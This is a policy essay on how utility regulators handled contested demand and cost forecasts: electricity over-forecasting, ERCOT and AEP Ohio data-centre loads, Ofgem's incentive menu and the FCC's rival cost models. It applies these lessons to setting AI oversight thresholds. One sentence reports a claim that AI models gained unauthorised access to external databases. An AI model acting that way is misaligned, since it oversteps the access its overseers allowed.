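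In the late 1970s, some utility forecasters still expected electricity demand to grow about 6 percent a year over the next decade, according to NREL, a US government energy laboratory. That would have raised demand 79 percent in ten years. Actual growth was 3.0 percent a year, or 34 percent over ten years, so a power system built for the forecast would have been a third too large.

*NERC summary load forecasts*, a study by the consultancy National Economic Research Associates, suggests that forecasters did not foresee the economic slowdown and either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would cut back in response. Forecasters could have made these mistakes honestly. But the repeated corrections should have warned regulators, because a forecaster who revises in the same direction year after year will probably have to revise the latest forecast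 that way too.

Utilities cancelled about a hundred planned nuclear reactors between 1972 and 1982. The most expensive failure was at the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in Washington State. It began building five reactors in the 1970s because forecasters expected the Pacific Northwest to run short of power. Demand fell short of the forecasts, while the estimated cost of all five reactors rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. In January 1982 the group abandoned the fourth and fifth.

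The Washington Public Power Supply System had borrowed $2.25 billion for two reactors that it later abandoned. To secure the debt, 88 utilities had signed contracts promising to pay whether or not the reactors ever produced power. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had no authority to sign those contracts. The group defaulted that summer, then the largest municipal bond default in American history. Bondholders bore most of the loss on the two abandoned reactors, while electricity customers went on paying for the group's other three, only one of which ever opened. The demand forecast was equally wrong for all five reactors, but the contracts determined who paid for each.

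Over-forecasting continued after the 1980s. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues examined the long-term forecasts that twelve western utilities made in the mid-2000s and found that most had overestimated growth in consumption and peak demand, largely because they expected too much economic growth. RMI, a clean-energy research group, found that for at least a decade planners had overestimated growth by an average of one percentage point for each year of the forecast. At that rate, a forecast is about 10 percent too high after ten years, more than enough to justify the unneeded plant in the example above.

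### Judging the spending afterwards

When customers objected to paying for these plants, regulators applied two tests. Under the prudence test, they considered whether a reasonable manager, knowing what the company knew at the time, would have spent the money. Under the used-and-useful test, they considered whether the plant actually served customers.

Long Island Lighting failed the prudence test over its Shoreham nuclear plant. In 1985 New York's commission found that the company had wasted about $1.4 billion through bad management, and refused to let it charge customers for the waste.

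Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility, passed the prudence test but still lost its investment in four cancelled nuclear reactors. In 1967 it had joined other utilities in a plan to build seven reactors, and in 1980 the group cancelled four of them. The state commission found both decisions reasonable at the time. But a Pennsylvania law barred utilities from charging customers for plants that were not in use, so Duquesne could not recover the roughly $35 million it had spent on the four. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1989.

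Hindsight weakens both tests. The used-and-useful test openly relies on it, so a company can lose money because of a forecast that almost everyone shared. Companies that expect such losses may build too little or demand a higher return for the risk. The prudence test forbids hindsight, but the people applying it already know that demand fell short and have to set that knowledge aside. The test also protects companies that relied on the same mistaken forecast as everyone else. A utility that relied on NERC's forecast in 1975 looks prudent, although the whole industry was wrong.

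A regulator can reduce the problem by requiring a company to file its forecast, data and reasons before it spends the money. A later reviewer can then judge the decision from that filing instead of from memory. The same would apply to an AI developer's prediction that its next model will not be dangerous.

### Data centres and the new forecasts

Wilson and colleagues added up the forecasts that American utilities and grid operators filed with federal regulators. In 2022 the filers expected the national summer peak to grow by 24 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) over five years. They raised their five-year growth forecast to 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025, whereas NERC's earlier forecasters had lowered theirs every year.

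Data centres account for about 90 GW of the 166 GW. Analysts who work from expected shipments of computer chips forecast about 65 GW by 2030, so Wilson and colleagues think the utilities' figure is about 25 GW too high. The chip figure is a useful check because a data centre can't use power for chips it doesn't have, however many sites its owner has reserved. Wilson and colleagues also warn that the total forecast could be too low.

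The widest gap between requests and reality is in Texas, where the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the grid:

| Texas demand | GW |
|---|---|
| Large data centres and other large users already running, April 2026 | 5.9 |
| Record peak for the whole grid, August 2023 | 85.5 |
| Peak in 2032, base forecast | 111 |
| Peak in 2032, including the new users that transmission companies reported | 368 |
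| Requests to connect, August 2026 | 474 |

Reuters' *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (2026) reported the base forecast, which covers ordinary growth and the large users already connected. The record peak comes from ERCOT (2026), and the figures for requests and running users come from Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. About 90 percent of the requested power is for data centres.

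ERCOT produced the 368 GW forecast because state rules required it to use the figures that transmission companies reported. ERCOT (2026) acknowledged in its June review that few people in the industry found the forecast credible, and ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reported that ERCOT itself considers such forecasts wrong.

Many requests are speculative, and some are duplicates. A developer who wants one data centre can apply at several sites and build at whichever gets power first, so forecasters may count the same demand several times. A utility can't see the applications its customers make elsewhere, so AEP Texas, a transmission company, requires applicants to disclose overlapping requests (Data Center Frontier). Its parent company, American Electric Power (AEP), had 190 GW of requests across its territory in October 2025 but financial commitments for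 only 24 GW by 2030 (S&P Global, 2025).

### How ERCOT discounts the requests

In 2025 ERCOT published a lower forecast next to the one based on the companies' figures. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) explains the three discounts, which come from the record of earlier projects:

1. ERCOT delayed every project by 180 days, the average delay among projects due between 2022 and 2024.
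2. It cut each data centre to 49.8 percent of the power requested, because the average site's highest use had been about half of its request.
3. If the customer had not signed a contract and the transmission company had only vouched for the project in a letter, ERCOT cut it again, to 55.4 percent. That was the share of such projects due in 2024 that had actually started using power.

A 1,000 MW data centre with a signed contract therefore counted as 498 MW, and one with only a letter counted as 276 MW. These are much better estimates than the original requests, but they depend on new projects behaving like old ones. The 55.4 percent comes from a single year, before the largest wave of applications. *Forecasting for Large Loads* (Wilson and Meyer, 2025) points out that forecasters have little history for these facilities and that the technology is changing fast. Some sites may also have still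 been adding equipment when ERCOT measured their use, which would make 49.8 percent too low.

In May 2026 ERCOT asked the Texas utility commission to let it adjust the 368 GW forecast by one of two methods. The first would again apply a success rate from past projects. *System Operations Update* (Woodfin, 2026) describes how ERCOT used grid measurements and satellite images to check which data centres had started up. The second, which ERCOT preferred, would count only projects that had completed enough technical studies to enter "Batch Zero", a joint study of all the large users competing for the same grid. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) argues that this is a firmer starting point because transmission companies will build lines for those projects. The commission agreed in June.

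*ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) reports that about 205 GW of requests had qualified for the study by late July. Only the most advanced group, about 65 GW and perhaps 25 GW more, would count in the forecast. Adding this group to the base forecast would give a 2032 peak of roughly 176 to 201 GW, plus some medium-sized users. That is about half the April figure, although the only change is which applications ERCOT counts.

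Completed studies show that a project is serious, but they don't show how much power it will use. If these data centres also draw only half of what they request, the new forecast will still be too high. The forecast is also late. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centre projects, and ERCOT missed its deadline for classifying them. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that the resulting pause could also affect the long-term forecast.

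### Making customers back their forecasts with money

Ohio dealt with the same problem by charging customers for power they reserve but don't use. AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, had stopped accepting new data centres because 50 customers had asked for a total of 30 GW (E&E News, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). In May 2024 it asked for stricter financial terms so that other customers would not have to pay for grid improvements built for data centres (AEP Ohio, 2025). The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (2025) approved the terms in July 2025, adopting a settlement between the company, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others.

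A large new data centre in AEP Ohio's territory must now show that it can afford its project and sign a contract for a stated amount of power. It must then pay for at least 85 percent of that amount for up to 12 years, including a start-up period of up to four years. A data centre that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 MW pays for 85 MW. A data centre that cancels owes an exit fee.

The 30 GW of initial interest fell to 13.0 GW when developers had to file formal applications and to 5.6 GW when they had to sign contracts, a drop of more than 80 percent in less than a year. The gigawatt figures come from AEP Ohio's February 2026 letter to the commission, described in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

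Some of the missing 24 GW may have been real projects that developers moved to other states or decided to power themselves. Still, the utility learned through the tariff which customers would pay for what they had requested, which the original list of requests had not shown.

A contract doesn't fully settle the forecast, because it shows how much power a customer will pay for, not how much it will use. Before the new terms took effect, AEP estimated Ohio demand by starting with roughly 35 GW of requests, keeping only customers who controlled their land and were ready to sign, and counting 60 percent of what those customers requested. According to AEP, 60 percent was the minimum those customers would have to pay for under the rules at the time. With an 85 percent minimum, the same method would give a higher forecast even if nobody used any more power. The data centres that ERCOT studied used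 about 50 percent of what they had requested.

A higher demand forecast raises all customers' bills because they share what PJM, the grid operator for Ohio and neighbouring states, pays power plants to be available for the forecast peak. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members pay these bills, accused AEP Ohio of still overstating demand by at least 3.3 GW when its forecast stood at 13 GW, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. If only signed contracts count, the excess was more than 7 GW.

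The manufacturers have also challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. They object that the utility singled out one industry and never gave regulators concrete evidence for its claim of 30 GW, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The later collapse in requests supports their objection about the evidence, but it also suggests that the tariff was needed. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had opposed the settlement and proposed other terms. Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), from the state's consumer advocate, says those terms would have put more of the cost on households.

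A similar rule for AI would require each large developer to pay a deposit and file a yearly forecast of its largest planned training run and the capabilities it expects from the resulting model. Data centre developers had exaggerated their needs, but an AI developer usually gains by appearing to stay below an oversight threshold, so the deposit would have to discourage low forecasts. For example, a developer that used more than twice the training compute it had forecast could lose part of its deposit and immediately become subject to the stricter duties.

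The main objection is that a developer controls how much compute it uses but can't fully control what the resulting model can do. Financial penalties for unexpected capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. It would be safer to penalize only errors in the compute forecast. An unexpected capability could lead to a report and more testing, with no fine for a developer that discloses it promptly.

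### A menu that rewards honest forecasts

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, used an information quality incentive to try to make honest forecasts the most profitable choice for gas and electricity network companies. These companies forecast their own spending for each price-control period, and a high forecast would normally get them a larger allowance. Under the incentive, a high forecast also reduced a company's upfront reward, or turned it into a penalty, and reduced the share of any savings the company could keep.

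The following example uses invented figures in millions of pounds. Ofgem's estimate of the company's costs is 100. The allowance weights that estimate at 75 percent and the company's forecast at 25 percent, as Ofgem's rule did. The last three columns show the company's gain or loss at different actual costs.

| Company's forecast | Allowance | Company's share of savings or overspending | Upfront payment | Actual cost 100 | Actual cost 110 | Actual cost 120 |
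|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 50% | +3.0 | **+3.0** | −2.0 | −7.0 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 40% | +1.5 | +2.5 | **−1.5** | −5.5 |
| 120 | 105.0 | 30% | −0.5 | +1.0 | −2.0 | **−5.0** |

A company that expects to spend 110 and says so receives 1.5 upfront, overspends its allowance by 7.5 and bears 40 percent of that, or 3.0, so it loses 1.5 overall. If it claims 120, its allowance rises and it bears only 1.5 of the overspend, but it also pays a penalty of 0.5, so it loses 2.0. If it claims 100, it gets a larger reward but bears half of an overspend of 10, and again loses 2.0. In each of the last three columns, the honest forecast gives the best result, shown in bold. As under a price cap, the company still gains by cutting costs.

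The calculation holds only if Ofgem's estimate stays at 100 whatever the company claims. In practice, Ofgem set the benchmark by combining its own cost estimates with the plans companies submitted, according to Utility Week. Suppose that when the company in the example claims 120 instead of 110, Ofgem's estimate rises from 100 to 102, and the same menu now starts from 102. The company then loses about 1.2, less than the 1.5 it loses by honestly claiming 110. Exaggerating by 10 therefore leaves it better off even though Ofgem's estimate rises by only 2.

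Ofgem recognised the problem and, in *Business plans and totex incentive workshop* (2018), considered a simpler version of the incentive that would be less sensitive to companies' forecasts, along with two alternatives. It dropped the incentive from the price controls that began in 2021. For the electricity distribution companies, whose next control came later, Oxera describes a separate reward for good business plans and a share of savings that depends on how confident Ofgem is in its cost estimates. The new system gives up the mathematical result, but a regulator that can estimate a cost independently has less need for the company's forecast.

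An AI regulator could offer developers a similar menu. A developer that forecast a small training run would have to do little testing in advance but would face a large penalty for exceeding its forecast. One that forecast a large run would have to do more testing but would face a smaller penalty. Developers would have to file compute forecasts and let an auditor check their final totals.

The flaw that undermined Ofgem's menu would probably be worse in AI. Only a few companies train the largest models, and most of what a regulator knows about future training runs comes from them, so each company's forecast would strongly influence the benchmark used to judge it. The regulator would need other evidence, such as chip sales and the power use of data centres, before a menu could work. Even then, a menu would suit forecasts of compute better than forecasts of capability, because a developer can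 influence a test score by choosing how much effort to put into testing.

### One public forecast for every decision

A 1974 law created the California Energy Commission, the public agency that forecasts the state's electricity demand. Utilities must give the commission their data and their own forecasts. Its staff then build a separate forecast from information on population, the economy, weather, buildings and electric vehicles. They present drafts at public workshops, where utilities and consumer groups can challenge them, and the commissioners vote on the final version.

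The California Public Utilities Commission uses this forecast to decide how much power utilities must buy, and the state's grid operator uses it to plan transmission lines. The agencies agree in advance which version to use for each purpose, such as the one for an average summer or the one for an unusually hot summer. As a result, a utility can't present a high forecast when it wants to build a plant and a low one in another proceeding, and the agencies don't each have to settle the same dispute about population growth.

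A public forecaster does not profit from building a plant, but its errors still affect every decision that relies on its forecasts. In August 2020 an extreme heat wave caused rolling blackouts in California. The energy agencies' own inquiry found that the state's planning targets had not kept pace with climate change. Planners had based those targets on demand in an average year plus a margin.

For AI, a public forecaster would need developers' training compute totals, planned chip purchases and test results, including those for unreleased models. It could keep each company's figures confidential and publish one yearly forecast, with ranges, of how many models will pass each compute threshold and how capable models trained with a given amount of compute will be. Lawmakers and agencies would then use the same forecast to set their thresholds.

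The main objection to relying on one forecaster is that every threshold based on its work would share its errors. If it underestimated how fast training methods were improving, those thresholds would all be too high, and no other agency would have the data to notice. The forecaster could limit this risk by giving outside researchers secure access to the data and publishing how its past forecasts compared with what happened. NERC's annual forecasts were public, so anyone could see that they kept falling. Most AI developers' forecasts of their own models are not public, so outsiders can't check whether they have been wrong in the same direction every year.

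## How far the comparison with AI holds

The case for borrowing procedures from telephone and electricity regulation has four premises:

1. The regulator has to act on a forecast.
2. The regulated company knows more about its own future than the regulator does.
3. Forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low harm different people, by different amounts.
4. The regulator can revise the decision later.

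The conclusion that procedures which worked for utilities should also work for AI thresholds rests on an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that such arguments use known similarities between two things as evidence of a further similarity. They can make a conclusion more likely but can't prove it.

More similarities don't necessarily strengthen the comparison. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* summarises the theory of the philosopher Paul Bartha, who looks at how the shared features are connected to the conclusion. For example, AI developers and electricity companies both own expensive buildings full of machines, but that has no bearing on how to choose between two forecasts. The comparison depends on why a procedure worked for utilities and whether the same reason applies to AI. Often it worked partly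 because regulators soon found out when a forecast was wrong, a reason missing from all four premises.

Some of the utility procedures did not work. A telephone factor that a court had found unexplained stayed in force, and the electricity industry's demand forecasts were too high for years. These failures can still be instructive. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Much of their value came from warnings about what would not work, and such warnings can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike.

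Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) argues that AI models resemble electric infrastructure and that governments should regulate them as utilities. Borrowing a method for handling disputed forecasts requires far less resemblance than regulating AI as a utility does.

### Acting on a forecast

A phone company has to keep charging customers, so its regulator must choose a number, but a legislature can decide not to set an AI threshold. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, prefer to rely on the common law, the rules that courts develop case by case. Under it, people harmed by an AI system could sue for negligence or a defective product, and the trials would reveal facts that no legislature could have predicted. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, makes a similar case for doing less.

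Lawsuits work best when the person responsible can pay for the harm. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, American bills set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer with yearly revenue below California's $500 million line might be unable to pay a judgment that large, and compensation cannot reverse deaths. Dickinson and Frazier accept "targeted, temporary statutes" for risks that are truly new and systemic. A threshold law with an expiry date would qualify, so the two sides are closer than they seem on the worst harms. A regulator has much less need to act on a forecast of ordinary harms.

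### What the company knows

AI most closely resembles the utilities in that the companies know much that outsiders don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models. Few outsiders can rerun a laboratory's tests, just as few could rebuild a utility's demand model. In both fields, a single number can also be worth a lot of money. Each tenth of a point in the telephone factor was worth $23 million a year, and a compute threshold that triggered a pause could cost a developer far more.

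However, AI developers know less about their own products than phone companies did. A phone company could find its costs in its accounts, while an AI developer can only predict what its next model will be able to do. Deposits and penalties can only make a company reveal what it already knows.

### Who pays for an error, and who can be repaid

An error in a telephone price mostly moves money from one party to another. If a cap lets a company overcharge its customers by $100 million a year for two years, the regulator can order $200 million in later price cuts, plus interest, because the company still has the money. But if an AI threshold is too high and a model below it enables an attack that does $1 billion in damage, lowering the threshold recovers nothing, because nobody gained what the victims lost.

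Electricity is an intermediate case. A regulator can't unbuild an unneeded power station, but it can still decide whether customers or shareholders pay for it.

Revising an AI threshold therefore works better when it was set too low than when it was set too high. A threshold that is too low takes up some of developers' staff time with unnecessary reports, but only until the regulator raises it. Lowering a threshold after a disaster can protect only against later disasters. A regulator who expects to revise the threshold should start with a lower one, at least when crossing it triggers only reports.

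In telephone cases, both sides also had the money and the motive to pay for rival forecasts. The people who might be harmed by an AI model outside the oversight rules don't know that they are the ones at risk, and many may live in another country, so a regulator who wants a rival forecast will probably have to pay for it. A settlement between the interested parties would also suit AI poorly, because nobody would represent the people most at risk.

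Revision can be harder for legal reasons too. Utility commissions change a price cap by their own order, but the American AI thresholds are in statutes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably update its law, while changing a federal law can take years even when there is general agreement. The EU moved quickly under pressure in May 2026, when negotiators provisionally agreed to delay key duties in the AI Act less than three months before most of the Act's duties were due to begin. They did so after complaints about the late publication of standards, among other things (Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations*). But that change relaxed the law, and the pressure came partly from industry, so it doesn't show that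 the EU would tighten a threshold as fast.

### Measuring the error

Anyone who adds up a phone bill should get the same total, and regulators can tell from a company's accounts within a few years whether its price cap was too generous. The number of models above a compute threshold is almost as easy to check. Capability is much harder to measure, because the result depends on which test is used and how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which compares AI testing with drug trials and aviation safety, notes that experts disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

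Whether AI progress appears to be speeding up can depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth.

A telephone price cap could do some good even if it rested on a poor productivity estimate, because low prices directly benefit customers. A compute threshold protects the public less directly, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may still be dangerous.

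### Speed and borders

Utility technology has sometimes changed quickly. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes rapid change in American energy over the past twenty years, including the growth of shale gas, solar power and batteries. Telephone equipment was also changing quickly in the 1980s.

The compute needed for a given AI capability still falls much faster than telephone prices did under the caps. With an X of 6.5, capped prices fell about 24 percent relative to inflation over four years. If AI training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed falls by 24 percent in about three months. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, that takes about six weeks.

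Utilities also can't easily leave their territory. *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?* describes the traditional bargain, in which a company received a legally protected monopoly and accepted a duty to serve everyone in its territory under a state commission's supervision. AI developers have no protected territory and no duty to serve, so they can keep a model out of a market whose rules they dislike.

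*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by four American companies between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States, or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7 percent. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, but the data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Companies evidently hold models back over legal risk, and a heavier duty would give them more reason to do so.

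Foreign competition makes the heaviest duties harder to justify. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and says the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A country that paused alone for longer than that could lose its lead without making frontier AI safer. State electricity commissions have not had to worry about foreign utilities taking over their customers. Foreign competition is a serious objection to a pause by one country, but a weak one to reporting, which barely slows a developer down.

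### Can rules keep up with the technology?

Critics of fixed rules think that AI changes too fast for such rules to work. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that nearly every major frontier AI law, in force or in draft, was based on the assumption that larger pre-training runs were the main source of new capabilities, and that recent events had undermined this assumption. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht writes that the AI Act's drafters repeatedly targeted the technology of the day and then found that it had changed.

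Dickinson and Frazier add that outdated statutes tend to survive because companies organise their business around them and groups of people come to depend on the compliance work. Regulatory mistakes in large markets can also spread elsewhere. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and helped make flame-retardant chemicals common, whose harm to health people understood only later.

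Planned adaptive regulation is one answer to these critics. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, define it by two conditions: the government commits in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch, and it systematically tries to collect new facts for that review. They assessed 32 American initiatives meant to keep old rules up to date. More than half had never been carried out, as far as they could tell, or had not changed any rule in substance. Some of the rest changed rules without collecting new evidence, while others, such as a programme that evaluated highway safety rules, collected evidence but did not change the rules. Only five met both conditions.

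The best developed of the five cases covers air pollution. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years. Staff summarise the latest science, an outside committee checks the summary, and other officials then decide whether to change the standard. For airborne particles, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform future reviews. As the evidence improved, the agency changed what it measured as well as the permitted amount. It first regulated all suspended particles, then only those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. An AI regulator might similarly need to stop counting training operations and measure something else.

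The five cases McCray and colleagues describe show that planned adaptation can work where the stakes are high and the science is changing. But only five of the 32 initiatives qualified, which supports Dickinson and Frazier's doubt that politicians will deliver it. Agencies worry that changing their minds will make them look weak, and companies may prefer a poor rule to an unpredictable one. Where an agency did adopt the approach, it had come from outside the agency, often from Congress. Interest has continued, and a 2016 conference considered planned adaptation for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine, according to IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018).

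California's SB 53 meets part of the definition. From January 2027, a state department must advise the legislature every year on "whether and how to update" the law's main definitions (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). Developers' incident reports will also provide new information. But the legislature doesn't have to act on the advice, so the law could stay the same even if new information supports changing it.

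The EU has a similar weakness. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, compared eight EU digital laws and found many review clauses but little that forces a change. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" propose revisions after a technological breakthrough, and no other body can start the process. Schrepel wants defined triggers that several bodies could use. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes advantages to leaving the triggers open, because detailed rules can't cover every contingency.

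The EPA's record suggests a compromise in which the law fixes when a review must happen but leaves officials free to consider whatever evidence has appeared. The agency missed its five-year deadlines, but because those deadlines were in the law, opponents could sue, and several reviews began only after courts ordered the agency to proceed.

### The evidence dilemma

Planned reviews are useful only if evidence arrives between them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so quickly, governments that act early may lock in policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill in July 2025 had already quoted the International AI Safety Report's warning about the dilemma, and reported critics'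 view that the evidence was too limited to justify regulation.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a partial solution. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. Some of the risks are no longer hypothetical. According to the Carnegie report, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves give readers reason to look carefully at the case for trusting companies, but they don't weaken the case for checking them.

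Utility regulators rarely faced this dilemma in the same form. A phone company kept accounts whether or not its price cap was right, so regulators got evidence even under a bad rule. In AI, much of the evidence reaches the government only because a rule requires it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that reducing uncertainty was arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. That is a reason to start with a reporting threshold, even if it is initially set at the wrong level.

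However, a threshold used to gather evidence produces reports only on the models above it. A separate analysis of SB 53 by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the example of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which fell below the threshold although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If most danger came from models below the threshold, the reports would make the threshold look better than it was. A regulator should therefore also test a sample of smaller models, or require brief reports on them. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that law must create the means of making rules as well as the rules themselves, and discusses a register of frontier models as an example. Extending such a register below the threshold would show a regulator which smaller models to test.

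### Which lessons transfer

| Lesson from utility regulation | Does it transfer? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the exact number and any evidence left out | Whole | It requires only a written record |
| File forecasts in advance and compare them with results | Whole | A dated forecast prevents hindsight in AI too |
| Allow for the unequal cost of errors | Altered | Legislators must weigh compliance costs against lives |
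| Discount companies' plans, or make companies back them with money | Altered | It suits compute but not capability |
| Use one public forecast | Altered | The forecaster needs data on unreleased and foreign models |
| Review the number on a schedule | Altered | Gaps of four or five years are too long, and the measure itself may need to change |
| Let the interested parties settle the number | Not at all | The people most at risk can't take part |
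| Repay the victims of a wrong forecast | Not at all for irreversible harm | No later payment can undo it |

Telephone regulators could try a number more safely because refunds were possible if it proved wrong. An AI regulator needs some protection that works before a wrong threshold is corrected, such as the European Commission's power to designate a dangerous model even if it falls below the threshold.

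## Testing rival experts against each other

An AI regulator can't compensate the victims of a badly set threshold, so it needs to find the mistakes in a forecast before relying on it. Utility commissions do this by having experts who disagree examine each other's data and answer questions under oath.

### How a rate case works

A rate case begins when a utility asks for new prices and files sworn written testimony from its experts. Other parties then join, usually the commission's staff, a state-funded consumer advocate who represents households, and large industrial customers. In many states, staff who testify in a case may not privately advise the commissioners deciding it.

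Suppose a utility forecasts that demand will peak at 12,000 MW in ten years. The consumer advocate sends data requests, which are written questions the utility must answer, and asks for a working copy of its forecasting model. From the answers, the advocate learns that 600 MW of the forecast comes from two planned data centres with no contracts. The advocate's expert files testimony that leaves both out, which lowers the peak to 11,400 MW. In written rebuttal, the utility's expert produces a contract that one of the data centres, a 350 MW site, has since signed. Lawyers cross-examine both experts at a public hearing, where the utility's expert admits that the company's last three forecasts were too high. The commission adopts 11,750 MW and explains in a written order why it counted one site and left out the other.

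The data requests mattered most in this invented case, because nobody could have challenged the 600 MW figure without knowing where it came from. Cross-examination is good at bringing out facts that an expert would rather not mention, but it is worse at showing which of two statistical methods is sounder, because a fluent witness with a poor model can be more convincing than a nervous one with a good model.

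American federal agencies usually make rules by notice and comment instead. The agency publishes a draft, anyone may send in written comments, and the agency has to respond to the significant ones. The FCC set its disputed productivity factors for telephone companies this way. Notice and comment is cheaper than a trial and open to people who can't afford a lawyer. But a commenter can submit a forecast without handing over the data behind it, and many comments arrive on the last day, too late for a rival to answer. Agency staff then have to work out which of two contradictory studies is wrong.

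### Three models of one telephone network

The FCC got much more out of notice and comment in the late 1990s, when it reformed subsidies for rural telephone service. It had decided to base them on what an efficient company would spend to build the network with current technology. Nobody had built such a network, so the FCC had to estimate the cost with a computer model that located the customers, calculated the cable needed to reach them and added up the expense.

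Sharkey's *The Design of Forward Looking Cost Models for Local Exchange Telecommunications Networks* describes how two groups of companies submitted rival models. AT&T and MCI sponsored the HAI model, while US West, Sprint and BellSouth sponsored the Benchmark Cost Proxy Model (BCPM). AT&T and MCI stood to pay for much of the subsidy that local companies would receive. In Florida, a supporter of BCPM told the state commission that the HAI model had severe engineering flaws and substantially underestimated costs.

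The FCC decided in 1997 that neither model was accurate enough, but it let their sponsors keep improving them. Its staff also built a third, the Hybrid Cost Proxy Model (HCPM). The FCC (1998) released a version that July as the views of individual staff members, so that critics could challenge it before the agency committed to it. Anyone could download the program, which was still available on the FCC's *Hybrid Cost Proxy Model (HCPM)* (2009) page a decade later. States could submit their own cost studies, but the FCC (1997) required them to use publicly available data and calculations.

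The three models gave different answers to basic design questions, which the FCC's *Federal-State Joint Board on Universal Service* (1998) settled one at a time:

| Design question | HAI (AT&T and MCI) | BCPM (local companies and Sprint) | HCPM (FCC staff) | FCC's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to put customers whose location is unknown | Around the edge of their census block | Along roads | Evenly across a square | BCPM's |
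| How to group customers who share equipment | Join nearest neighbours | Lay a grid over the map | Split one large group until the parts are small enough | HCPM's |
| How long a copper line may be | 18,000 feet | 12,000 feet | No position | HAI's |

The FCC gave reasons an engineer could check. Census blocks often end at a river or ditch, so HAI's method could place homes in the water. A grid line could cut through a village and, in the worst case, divide it into four areas that each needed separate equipment. BCPM's sponsors wanted to ignore known customer locations in any area where fewer than 80 percent were known, but offered no evidence for that threshold, and the FCC rejected it.

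In the dispute over copper lines, BCPM's sponsors cited a Bell Labs manual to support a 12,000-foot limit. Longer lines lower the estimated cost because more customers can share each piece of electronic equipment. The FCC read the manual and found that the passage described a network for high-speed data and video, which the subsidy did not cover. It chose 18,000 feet because few customers subscribed to such services. The FCC had read the manual correctly, but it designed the network for a kind of demand that soon changed, as home broadband became common within a decade.

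The staff model also helped expose an error that the two sides might have left alone. HAI and BCPM both moved customers into squares or rectangles before calculating cable routes. Sprint showed that HAI's version of this step could underestimate the length of the cables and the cost of the network. The FCC concluded that BCPM probably had a similar fault in thinly populated areas. BCPM's sponsors had little reason to publicize a flaw in their own model, nor did AT&T and MCI, because the flaw lowered their rivals' cost estimate. A regulator who listens only to two opponents can miss mistakes that neither gains from pointing out.

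The FCC settled the design of the model before the prices of cable, equipment and capital, and its 1998 order set no subsidy amounts. This made it harder for a party to win support for a poor design by pointing to the money it would bring. Parties still had some temptation to favor a design for its payout, because each side could run the models privately. The process was also slow. The FCC asked for comments on the design in July 1997, chose one in October 1998, and still had no final prices when the new system was due to start in July 1999.

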